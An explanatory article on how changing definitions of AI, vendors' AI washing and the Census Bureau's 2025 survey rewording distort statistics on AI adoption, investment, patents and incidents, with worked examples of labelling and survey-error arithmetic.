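# How changing definitions of AI distort statistics on adoption, investment, patents and incidents

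## What counts as AI, and why does the answer affect the numbers?

In November 2025, the US Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether firms used artificial intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, by the economist Goldschlag, reports that the measured share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17 percent with the new wording.

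Governments, investors and forecasters follow AI through statistics such as how many businesses use it, how much money goes into AI companies, how many AI patents inventors file, and how often AI systems do harm. Each statistic depends on decisions about which software counts as AI. A manager filling in a questionnaire, a patent examiner, a database editor or an official may make those decisions, and in some datasets a language model now does. These labellers use different rules, and the rules keep changing. A total can therefore rise because AI has spread or because people have started to call more things AI, and readers can't tell which from the total alone.

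AI is hard to count partly because no clear boundary separates it from other software. A statistician can count fast internet connections by choosing a minimum speed and measuring each connection, but nobody can measure how much AI a program contains. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition of AI lawmakers have borrowed, acknowledges in its post *What is AI?* that there is "no clear red line but a continuum of features".

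### The OECD and EU definitions

The OECD's member countries began work on a definition in 2018 and agreed one in 2019. They chose to define "AI system" rather than "AI", on the view that a system is something policymakers can identify. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives defined by humans. The countries revised it in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. Under the revised text, the objectives may be implicit, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the list of outputs includes "content". Adding "content" directly affects counting because programs that generate text or images clearly fit the new list, whereas including them under the old one required arguing that their output was a kind of prediction.

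Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is close to the revised OECD text. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) splits this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. All software is machine-based. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act uses the word "may". A program that waits for a person to type something in has enough autonomy if it then produces the output by itself. Whether software counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers", which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". It covers machine learning, where a program derives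 its model from data, and programs that reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

The European Commission approved the guidelines in draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted them formally that July. They are not binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. They put four groups of software outside the definition:

- programs that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, even where they learn from data (for example, a model that approximates cloud physics so that a weather forecast runs faster);
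- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database;
- "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions without having learned from data;
- very simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

### Four systems against the two texts

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is AI under both definitions. The only complication is that the AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter from AI systems, so an official counting "AI systems" in Europe would count the chatbot and treat the model underneath it separately.

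Whether a spam filter counts as AI depends on how its makers built it. The Commission gives a filter trained on emails that people had marked as spam or not spam as an example of an AI system. A filter that uses a list of forbidden words somebody wrote runs on fixed human rules, so it falls outside the definition. The two look the same to users. The Commission and the OECD both place much of the inference in the building phase, which users never see. The OECD remarks that researchers find the intelligence there, while end users find it at runtime. An office manager filling in a survey therefore cannot apply either definition to the office's software without asking the vendor.

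Credit scoring has caused the most argument. A bank fits a regression to past borrowers' records to get weights for income, existing debts and other factors, then adds up the weighted values to score a new applicant. Banks mostly use logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes such as default, but linear regression raises the same question. Read literally, the OECD's definition covers this kind of scoring, because a machine derives a model from data and generates a prediction that affects somebody's loan. The OECD adds that its definition extends to simple systems. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between European Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines on the EU's definition. The next day, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines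 on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the published text left logistic regression out, as banks had asked.

The Commission accepts that regression models can infer, which was supposed to be the decisive test, but excludes them because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". The exclusion sits under a heading about mathematical optimisation, so the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that regression is excluded only when it serves optimisation and is otherwise AI. The heading supports that reading, but the Commission's stated reason is not specific to optimisation, which supports the banks' position. A survey of lenders could follow either reading in good faith, so a lender whose only model is a regression scorecard might or might not be counted as an AI user.

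The remaining case is the rules-based chatbot, which answers "refund" with a paragraph about refunds. The Commission excludes programs that only execute rules written by people, but it includes expert systems, which chain such rules together to reach a conclusion, and names early medical diagnosis programs among them. It also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining which ones. A chatbot with ten canned replies is excluded, and one that combines several hundred rules to diagnose a faulty boiler is probably included, but the Commission doesn't say where the line between them falls. The OECD is even more inclusive. One of its illustrations of an AI system's objectives is a driving system with the rule that it must stop at a red light.

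A statistician would want an operational definition, a rule precise enough that two people applying it to the same case would give the same answer. Neither the OECD's definition nor the Commission's is that precise. The OECD expects users to add criteria for particular contexts, and the Commission warns against applying its definition mechanically. The official boundary may also move, because the Commission plans to update its guidelines as new cases come up, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*, a notice from a society for technology lawyers.

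### The AI effect

People complained about AI's moving boundary long before there were laws about it. The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer calling a technique AI once it has become routine. Its best-known formulation, by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler says in his *CV* that this is a misquotation, and that around 1970 he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was criticizing people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence and so must find another word for whatever a machine manages to do. Douglas Hofstadter printed the version about AI in 1979.

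Another version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy, who gave the field its name. The common source is a 2012 column by Vardi, in *Artificial Intelligence*. The quotation researcher O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, found no attribution to McCarthy before October 2011, the month he died, so he may never have said it. The idea is older. O'Toole's earliest example is a 1971 remark, credited to the researcher Bertram Raphael, that AI was a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. O'Toole also notes that programs for symbolic mathematics, such as factorising polynomials, began as AI research and became a branch of algorithm design. The OECD gives a more recent example, optical character recognition, the software that turns a scanned page into text. It uses textbook AI methods, but the general public no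 longer regards it as AI.

The EU guidelines contain something like the AI effect. According to the Commission, one sign that a system is only basic data processing is that it has been in established use for many years. Age is a strange criterion for a count, since a program can stop qualifying as AI without any change to its code. The OECD and Commission texts are similar, but they classify similar chess programs differently. The OECD discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an AI system that reasons its way to good moves, while the Commission's example of a non-AI heuristic is a chess program that works on much the same principle.

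The effect may not always lower counts. O'Toole wonders whether the attitude is obsolete. When AI is fashionable, people have reasons to apply the term more broadly.

### Where the definition enters the count

A definition reaches a statistic through several choices, and the wording on the questionnaire is only the most visible.

Adoption figures depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. If one accountant in a firm of fifty uses a chatbot, a survey of firms may record the whole firm as a user, while a survey of workers records one person in fifty.

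The numbers also depend on who or what applies the AI label. In business surveys, that is whoever responds to the emailed questionnaire. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which draws on news reports, uses language models. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, they sort about 1,000 events a day and keep around ten, using criteria that build on the OECD's definition of an AI system.

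Goldschlag points out that AI use ranges from formal integration into production to occasional use by individual workers, and a yes-or-no question requires someone to set a threshold for how much use counts.

Finally, the numbers depend on the reference period. The Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey asked about AI use from 2020 to 2022, and its results came out in autumn 2024, so the newly published figures covered a period almost entirely before ChatGPT's release.

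These choices can distort the figures in different ways. If labellers make the same mistakes every year, the total will be consistently too high or too low, though its growth may still be informative. If the question or method changes on a particular date, it creates a series break, and figures from before and after cannot be compared directly. The Census Bureau's rewording created such a break, adding about seven percentage points at once. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows the new series moving between 17% and 20% over the following half-year.

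Definitional drift is a gradual change in what people count as AI while the official wording stays the same. Goldschlag expects it in surveys because respondents' idea of AI changes as the technology does. A break in the official definition has a date, and a careful agency will announce it, but drift isn't recorded in the documentation and looks like ordinary growth or decline on a chart.

### The arithmetic of a labelled count

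Precision and recall measure how well labellers identify AI. Precision is the share of items labelled AI that meet the definition, and recall is the share of items meeting the definition that were labelled AI. Both require a fixed definition.

Consider the items that meet the standard and also carry the label. Counting from the side of the true cases, there are true count × recall of them. Counting from the side of the labels, there are labelled count × precision. These are the same items, so the two products are equal, and dividing by precision gives

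labelled count = true count × recall ÷ precision

If there are 1,000 true cases and labellers work with a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.8, they find 400 of the true cases. These make up 80% of everything they label, so the labelled count is 500, of which 100 are mistakes. If recall then rises to 0.6 while precision stays the same, perhaps because more editors now work on the database, the labellers find 600 true cases and the count rises by half to 750, although the number of true cases has not changed.

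Other changes lead to the same 750:

| What changed | True cases | Recall | Precision | Labelled count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 500 |
| Labellers find more of the true cases | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 750 |
| Labellers let in more false ones | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 750 |
| AI really spreads | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 750 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these apart. The formula also shows why a wrong level can be tolerable. When recall and precision both hold steady, they cancel out of the growth rate. If the count rises from 500 to 750 while the true total rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the count is too low both times, but the 50% rise is correct.

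### The same problem in a survey

A survey of firms or people produces a share, and here it is easier to work with false answers. Some users say no, and some non-users say yes. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with imperfect tests for disease, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives their formula. Sensitivity, their name for recall, is the share of true users who say yes. Specificity is the share of non-users who say no. Then

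observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

and, solving for the truth,

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, because users and non-users are then equally likely to say yes and the answers carry no information. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* also gives the formula for precision, which is the first term of the observed share divided by the whole share. Rearranging this formula gives the counting formula, with shares in place of counts.

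Suppose 10% of firms use AI, but in a survey 30% of the users say no and 3% of the non-users say yes. The observed share is 7% plus 2.7%, or 9.7%, which is close to the truth only because the errors happen to offset each other. If true use doubles to 20%, the observed share rises to 16.4%, an increase of about 70% instead of 100%. Unlike with counts, constant error rates do not cancel here, because the false yeses come from non-users, whose number shrinks as AI spreads. False yeses also have a large effect when few firms use AI. With true use at 10%, an increase in the false-yes rate from 3% to 8% raises the observed share from 9.7% to 14.2%.

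False noes can be far more common than 30%. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* describes a Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 US adults in late 2024, in which 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. When asked about six specific products, such as navigation apps and streaming services, 99% had used at least one. If 99% is correct, the sensitivity of the general question was at most about 0.36. But the 99% also depends on how AI is defined. Weather apps were the most widely used product on the list, and the European Commission's guidelines don't count some of the machine learning used in weather forecasts as AI.

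Software that labels items as AI or non-AI can be accurate on individual items and still give a badly biased total, as Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) warn in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time for both AI and non-AI items, and it sorts 10,000 company websites, of which 1,000 describe AI use. It correctly labels 900 of those 1,000 as AI but also mislabels 900 of the other 9,000 as AI, so it counts 1,800.

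Statisticians can check a sample by hand and correct the total, and Meertens and colleagues compare two ways of doing so. The calibration method uses the shares of labelled and unlabelled items that turn out to be AI. It works in the year of the check. But if the true number then doubles to 2,000, the classifier labels 2,600 sites and the old correction reduces that to about 1,390, hiding most of the growth. The other method, essentially the survey formula above, uses the classifier's error rates and gives 2,000. It depends on those error rates staying the same, which Meertens and colleagues assume only from one month or quarter to the next. Over several years, that assumption is hard to defend without a fresh check by hand, because people keep changing what they mean by "AI".

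## How do companies' own labels change what is counted as AI?

Vendors usually decide what to call their software long before anyone collects statistics on it. The buyers, database editors and officials who later decide what counts as AI may have little to rely on beyond the wording on the vendor's website and in its investor presentations and product menus. Many vendors have reasons to use the term "AI" loosely. AI washing means presenting a product or company as using AI when it uses little or none. Vendors may also drop the term, because it can put off investors or customers and bring legal duties.

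### Start-ups with the AI label

The best-known check of such labels is in *The State of AI 2019*, a report by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures. MMC reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries one by one. In 1,580 of them, or 56%, it found evidence of AI "material to a company's value proposition", meaning that AI mattered to what the company offered its customers. MMC rounded this share up to "approximately 60%". Journalists subtracted the rounded figure from 100 and reported that 40% of Europe's AI start-ups didn't use AI. The unrounded share without such evidence is 44%, or 1,250 companies.

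A start-up that used AI in some minor way would fail the test, and MMC was judging from outside, so the 44% is not the share that lied. The title of SiliconANGLE's *40% of AI companies in Europe aren't doing AI at all* (2019) describes companies where AI wasn't central as doing no AI. According to the article, MMC took its list from companies that analytics sites such as PitchBook and Crunchbase considered AI companies. The Quint, citing Forbes, reported that such sites had often applied the label without the start-ups asking for it, although MMC's head of research thought most of the start-ups would know about it.

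A start-up has little reason to correct that kind of mistake. HEC Paris, a business school, wrote in its account of the review that companies with the AI label can attract 15 to 50% more funding than other technology firms. Some of that extra funding may not come from the label, since MMC also attributes AI companies' larger funding rounds to the nature of the technology and to plentiful capital.

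In the terms of the previous section, the list had a precision of 0.56. Its recall is unknown because MMC didn't search for AI start-ups that the sites had missed. MMC published a total of 1,600 AI start-ups in Europe, rounded from 1,580. Had it trusted the labels, the total would have been 2,830, or 79% higher. This is a rare case where the effect of labels on a published total is visible, because MMC checked them before publishing.

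### What a name is worth

"A Rose.com by Any Other Name" (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, measured the value of a fashionable label by studying companies that took internet-style names during the dotcom boom. Rau reports in *Name Changes* that over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74% more than investors would have expected from the wider market. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, and it did not fade afterwards.

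Some companies have tried the same with AI. Allbirds, a wool sneaker maker once worth $4 billion, sold its brand and other assets for $39 million in March 2026 and then announced that it was going into AI. Axios (2026) reported that its share price had since risen more than 300%. In the same week, the social media company Myseum renamed itself Myseum.AI, and its shares rose too. *Name changes as a bubble symptom* (2026), by the asset manager Acadian, lists 33 AI-themed name changes on major US exchanges since 2023, 17 of them in 2025. Most of the companies were very small.

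*AI Rebrands* (Farran, 2026) counted at least 28 US-listed companies that had rebranded or pivoted towards AI by July 2026. At their peaks, their combined value was 106% higher than in the week before the change. More than half of that gain has since disappeared, and seven of the companies are worth less than before. The 106% overstates the reward, because it measures each company at its peak and tiny companies' share prices are volatile. Farran's count is lower than Acadian's, although it was published three months later and includes pivots as well as new names, so even counts of AI relabelling depend on the criteria used.

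These companies are too few and too small to noticeably change a national total. The dotcom study separates the effect of a company's name from the effect of its business, and it found that the name alone was worth a great deal to shareholders.

### What companies say and whom they hire

MMC's review predates ChatGPT by more than three years. Much of the newer work studies publicly listed companies, which leave more records. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compares what 721 US companies told investors about AI with the people they employed, from 2016 to mid-2024. It excludes information and technology firms because Li wanted to study companies that use AI rather than sell it.

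Li measured "talk" from managers' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls. For each year, a program trained on that year's transcripts found the 100 terms closest in meaning to "AI", so that the vocabulary could change with the technology. Li then used ChatGPT to answer questions about each passage, and kept only those about current in-house AI work that needed staff with AI skills. Li measured "walk" as the share of a company's jobs whose descriptions, in employees' online résumés, contain at least one term from that year's AI vocabulary.

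Companies that talk more about AI do employ more AI staff. But large, well-funded companies do more of both, so Li also compared each company with itself over time. In that comparison, how much a company had talked about AI over the past eight quarters did not predict its AI workforce, though it had before 2019. More AI staff predicted more AI patents in the following quarters, while more talk about AI was associated with slightly fewer.

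The share of companies mentioning AI on their calls rose from almost zero in 2016 to about 20% by mid-2024. Measured by these mentions, adoption would appear to have risen steeply, but in the later years the mentions were a poor indicator of which companies were building up AI staff.

The résumé measure also has weaknesses. Employees write their own résumés, so an analyst who starts to describe the same job as "AI" raises the company's walk. A company that buys all its AI from a supplier may use AI heavily without employing any AI specialists. Li's filter partly addresses this problem by removing talk about outsourced AI, but it also limits the results to AI that companies build themselves.

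On a later conference poster, also titled *AI Washing*, Li analyzed passages about future plans instead of current work and reached the same conclusion. Li counted 246 cases in which AI talk was followed by no AI hiring for two years, and also found a possible motive. When a company talked about AI more than usual (by one standard deviation), its shares gained about 0.2% in the three days around the call, but this became a loss of 1.9% within a year. More AI staff brought no immediate gain but 9.3% over twelve months. After ChatGPT came out, AI talk rose most at companies whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price, with no matching rise in AI staff. AI talk also jumped on calls held within a week of a sale of new shares.

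Two papers try to improve on measures that rely only on text. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), on AI washing in China, warns that a company can be restrained in its written reports but exaggerate in promotional graphics and slides, where a text search won't find the exaggeration. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes software that compares a company's claims with its product videos, patents, job advertisements and research spending, and gives the company a risk score.

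One of its examples is a manufacturer whose annual report said that AI detected defects on all 12 of its production lines with 99.7% accuracy. The company's video showed a human inspector checking the parts the system had flagged. The manufacturer had applied for no AI patents in two years, advertised no AI jobs and spent little on research. The software gave it a score of 87.3, compared with 12.1 for a software company that made similar claims but had 14 new AI patent applications and many more AI vacancies.

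The first verdict is less certain than the score suggests. AI may have flagged the parts that a person then checks, and a factory that bought its inspection system from a specialist would have no reason to file patents or hire AI engineers. A method like this identifies companies that don't develop AI, but adoption surveys measure whether firms use it, so the score can't be applied to those surveys without a further check.

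### Cases that regulators brought

The case against the investment adviser Delphia shows what evidence can prove that a company's AI label is false. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged Delphia and another adviser, Global Predictions, with telling clients that they used AI in ways they did not. Both settled and agreed to pay $400,000 between them. According to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*, a law firm's summary, Delphia had said in its brochures, in a press release and on its website that machine learning analysed client data to shape its advice. When SEC staff examined the company in 2021, it admitted that it had no such algorithm. It corrected some of its statements and then, according to the SEC, made new false ones, including in a 2022 press release.

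In April 2025 the Justice Department and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors about the app's AI, which had helped it raise about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025). Saniger marketed Nate as a universal shopping cart that could complete a purchase from any online shop. Prosecutors claim that call-centre workers in the Philippines were making the purchases by hand, and the indictment put the automation rate at "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official accused Saniger of "covertly employing personnel" to keep up the illusion. These are allegations in an indictment, not a court's findings.

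In the Delphia and Nate cases, the decisive evidence came from inside the companies. A customer of Nate could not have labelled it correctly, because purchases went through as they would have with real automation. Neither could an editor adding Nate to a database, who would have seen a website that described AI.

The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how common AI washing is, because it depends on how hard regulators look for it. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC lawyers are watching for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly and, separately, for people who use AI to deceive social media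 users.

### Agent washing

Since 2025 the same thing has happened to the word "agent", which in AI means a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. The consultancy Gartner calls it "agent washing" when companies rename existing chatbots, assistants and automation tools as agents although these have little ability to act on their own. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at 130, and it earns money by helping clients choose between technology vendors, so the figure is an opinion and not a measurement.

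Agent washing can inflate a count of AI only when the relabelled product was not already AI. A chatbot built on a language model is AI under any of the official definitions, so calling it an agent adds to a count of agents but not to a count of AI. A tool that copies data between two programs by following a fixed script falls outside the European Commission's definition, but if its vendor renames it an "AI agent" and the buyer believes it, the tool enters both counts.

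### Dropping the label

Companies can drop a label as quickly as they adopt it. After internet shares crashed in mid-2000, far fewer companies added ".com" to their names and many removed it. Rau and his co-authors found that the shares of companies that removed it gained about 64% more than expected over the sixty days around the announcement. A count of internet companies by name would have shown a boom and then a collapse, both larger than the change in what the companies did.

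The AI market has not had a crash of that kind, and there is much less evidence of companies dropping the AI label. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) studied understatement, or "AI hushing". A company might play down its AI investment so that competitors don't learn what it is doing. Ju ranked companies each year by how much they discussed past AI investment in annual reports or earnings calls, ranked them again by their actual AI investment, and took the difference. Pressure from competitors' research spending pushed companies towards exaggeration, or "washing", rather than hushing. Because the measure compares ranks, it can show that one company exaggerates more than another, but not how much companies exaggerate in general, since the ranks would stay the same if every company doubled its AI claims.

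Legal duties give companies another reason to avoid calling their products AI. Systems outside the EU AI Act's definition escape its duties for AI systems, which helps explain why banks wanted logistic regression left out. Elsewhere, employers can decide for themselves that a hiring tool falls outside a law on automated hiring. Companies may also face more duties. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) summarises a working paper by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, who read over 7,800 corporate filings and found that about two-thirds of the AI disclosures stressed benefits and left out significant risks. They want the SEC to require companies to report AI incidents and describe how they govern AI. Those rules might produce better information about risk, but they would also make it more burdensome to admit that a product contains AI.

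This research shows an incentive to stop using the word "AI", but it doesn't measure how many companies have done so to avoid a duty. A company can also describe the same product to customers as "AI-powered" and to a regulator as statistical scoring. A survey of its customers would then count the product as AI, while an official register would not.

### From the label to the statistic

Suppose a company that sells scheduling software to small firms adds an "AI" badge in an update that changes nothing else. Months later, an office manager at one of those firms remembers the badge and answers on a government questionnaire that the firm uses AI. If the software already used machine learning, the badge has corrected what would otherwise have been a wrong answer. If it only follows fixed rules, the firm is now wrongly counted as an AI user.

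In the previous section's example, 10% of firms used AI and the survey showed 9.7%. Suppose that badges reduce the false noes from 30% to 20% of users and raise the false yeses from 3% to 5% of non-users. The survey would then show 8% plus 4.5%, or 12.5%. Measured adoption would grow by more than a quarter although no firm had changed what it does. Accurate badges would account for 1 point of the 2.8-point rise and false ones for the rest. The accurate badges would help the survey count users it had missed, but the growth they add would be just as fictitious.

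In the Gallup survey that Maese describes, most people didn't notice the AI in products they used, so an honest label could change many answers. But Gallup surveyed individuals, and its figures don't show how many businesses' answers have changed because of a vendor's label. For surveys, the evidence shows only that vendors have an incentive to label products as AI and that such labels could change answers when people haven't noticed the AI.

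Investment databases tag start-ups as AI companies, based on the start-up's own description or the database's, and analysts add up the money raised by every company with the tag. MMC's review shows that this labelling has a large effect on the number of companies counted, but MMC did not work out how much money had gone to the 1,250 that failed its test. If they were mostly small, the distortion in money would be well below 44%. A single well-funded company can increase the distortion, since any database that tagged Nate as AI would have added its $42 million to the total.

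Companies' tags also affect research on which jobs are exposed to AI. *Follow the money* (2024) presents an index of exposure by occupation, based partly on descriptions of 958 start-ups. Its researchers selected companies with AI-related tags on the website of Y Combinator, a US start-up investor, and gave their descriptions to Llama 3, a language model. The index therefore depends partly on how start-ups market themselves. More than half of the 958 received their funding after 2020. The researchers used the tags shown when they collected the data, so a company funded in 2012 that turned to AI a decade later would appear as an AI start-up of 2012.

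*Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) measures start-ups' AI activity from what they say on social media and in job advertisements, then checks the result against AI patents in case the companies exaggerated. The check covers only start-ups with at least one patent, which are probably the least likely to make empty claims. It also counts a patent as AI if the title or abstract, both written by the applicant, contains an AI keyword.

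A regulator may count the AI products on its market by searching the descriptions that manufacturers submit. Suppose the same 20 products that use machine learning stay on sale throughout. At first, 12 of their descriptions mention AI, and three other products' descriptions use "AI" for simple automation, so the search returns 15. If mentioning AI starts to help sales and 18 of the 20 manufacturers do so, the search returns 21, and the market seems to have grown by 40%. If the law then requires new tests for AI products and half of those 18 manufacturers drop the term, the search returns 12.

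The choice of search terms also affects the count. Li found that the words closest to "AI" on earnings calls changed considerably from year to year, with terms for generative AI becoming prominent only in 2023. A regulator that keeps its old list of terms will miss products described in new ones, and one that updates the list creates a break in the series. Li's results also come closest to measuring the effect of companies' labels on this kind of search, since a count of companies' statements about AI kept rising after those statements had stopped predicting AI hiring. But Li's was an academic study of what managers told investors. How far manufacturers adjust the descriptions they send to regulators can still only be inferred from their incentives, and the effect on any published total has not been measured.

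## Why did measured AI use by US businesses almost double in late 2025?

When the Census Bureau reworded its AI question in November 2025, measured use rose by about seven percentage points between consecutive readings. The effect of a new question is easier to isolate than the effect of vendors relabeling their products, because the question changes for every respondent at once while vendors change labels one product at a time.

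The figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which covers employers of all sizes outside farming. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000 (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025). The bureau surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business is asked to respond once every 12 weeks for a year. Only about one in ten replies. The bureau received some 20,000 answers per round in the last four rounds of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Allen, 2026).

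### The old question

In September 2023 the bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI, and respondents could answer yes, no or "do not know". A second question asked whether the business expected to use AI in the next six months. The bureau deliberately limited the first question to production. Allen explains that it chose this conservative wording to capture significant uses of AI.

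Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) puts the first reading of the share of US businesses using AI at 3.7%. Goldschlag puts the share at 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 and 10% in September 2025, with most of the growth coming late in that period. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the old series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. That date is approximate because a program chose it by searching for the best fit, but the acceleration happened while the survey's wording stayed the same.

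### Why the bureau changed it

In May 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal questionnaires, allowed the Census Bureau to add a longer set of AI questions to the survey. According to the bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*, the approval depended on cognitive testing, in which interviewers ask people to answer draft questions and explain how they understood them.

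Interviews with respondents also exposed two problems with the main question. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, quotes the bureau's account. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they "did not see their business as a producer of goods or services". Others answered no at first but turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or through features in software they already had.

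The new wording both clarifies the question and widens the definition of AI use, and the published accounts don't show how much of the rise comes from each. Suppose a consultancy uses AI to write reports for its clients but answers no because its manager thinks "goods or services" refers to a factory or a shop. That answer is wrong, and a clearer question would improve the survey's recall. A firm that uses AI only to screen job applicants, however, answered the old question correctly when it said no. If it now says yes, that is because the bureau has widened the definition.

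From 17 November 2025 the question asked about AI use "in any of its business functions". The examples of AI stayed the same.

### How much of the jump was real?

A government shutdown complicates the comparison. The Census Bureau collected no data from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, so about two months separate the last old reading from the first new one. A table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists the first new reading as 17.3% and the next three as between 17.2% and 17.8%.

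Some firms must have started using AI during the gap. At Poleg's rate of 4.4 points a year, two months would add about 0.7 points. That may be too low, because the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals about generative AI, recorded its fastest growth in workplace use that autumn. Allen reports that the share of people using generative AI at work grew by 31% over the year to November 2025. Even if business use had grown that much in two months, it would have risen only from 10% to about 13%, four points short of the first new reading. The change of wording therefore probably accounts for more than six of the seven points, and almost certainly for at least four.

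### Sectors and firm sizes

The wording raised some sectors' figures more than others. Allen compares five large industries and finds that reported use rose by the smallest percentage in professional services (lawyers, accountants, consultants and similar firms) and by the largest in manufacturing. The levels below are calculated from the increases Allen reports, and those for finance are rougher than the rest.

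| Sector | Old question | New question | Rise in points | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 10.6 | 47% |
| Finance | about 17% | about 30% | about 13 | about 80% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 159% |

Professional firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, and less than three times as likely under the new one. But the gap in percentage points grew from about 18 to 21. These figures don't show that manufacturers were either catching up or falling behind. Finance firms also seem to have nearly caught up with professional firms, with the gap between them falling from about six points to three.

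The difference probably arises because consultants and lawyers sell their office work as a service, so the old question already covered much of it. A manufacturer's office work only supports production, so a factory that used AI to write its advertisements had to answer no before November 2025 and yes afterwards. Goldschlag estimates that sector figures have standard errors of one to three points, and a rise of 7.5 points is well above that range.

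The new question also changed how measured adoption varies with firm size. Under the old question, adoption was highest among firms with at least 250 employees and those with fewer than five. Under the new question, the smallest firms report about the same use as others with fewer than 20 employees, and clearly less than larger firms. A large company has separate departments for functions such as marketing, personnel and IT, and it now counts as a user if any of them uses AI.

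In September 2025 the investment company Apollo used the old figures in a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Willison (2026) redrew the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and found that the share for the largest firms had slipped from around 14% in July to 12% in August. With the new wording, the same group was at about 30% by February 2026 and about 41% by October. The dip may have been noise, or large firms may really have cut back for a few months. The survey dropped the old question too soon afterwards to tell which.

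### What the old question missed

Alongside the new wording, the bureau ran a supplement of AI questions from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, long enough for all six panels to answer. The supplement covered 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and research. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of about 117,000 businesses.

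Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Most of them (57%) used it in no more than three functions. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common uses. The old question therefore asked about AI in an area where few firms use it.

If production is one of the rarest uses of AI, it is odd that 10% of firms said yes to the old question when only about 17% said yes to the new one. Many respondents probably never took "producing goods or services" literally. A marketing agency that lists its AI use under sales and marketing in the supplement could reasonably have told the old survey that it used AI to produce a service. Other respondents, as the interviews found, read the question so narrowly that they thought it didn't apply to them. The old series was therefore not a clean measure of AI use in production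 or of AI use in general.

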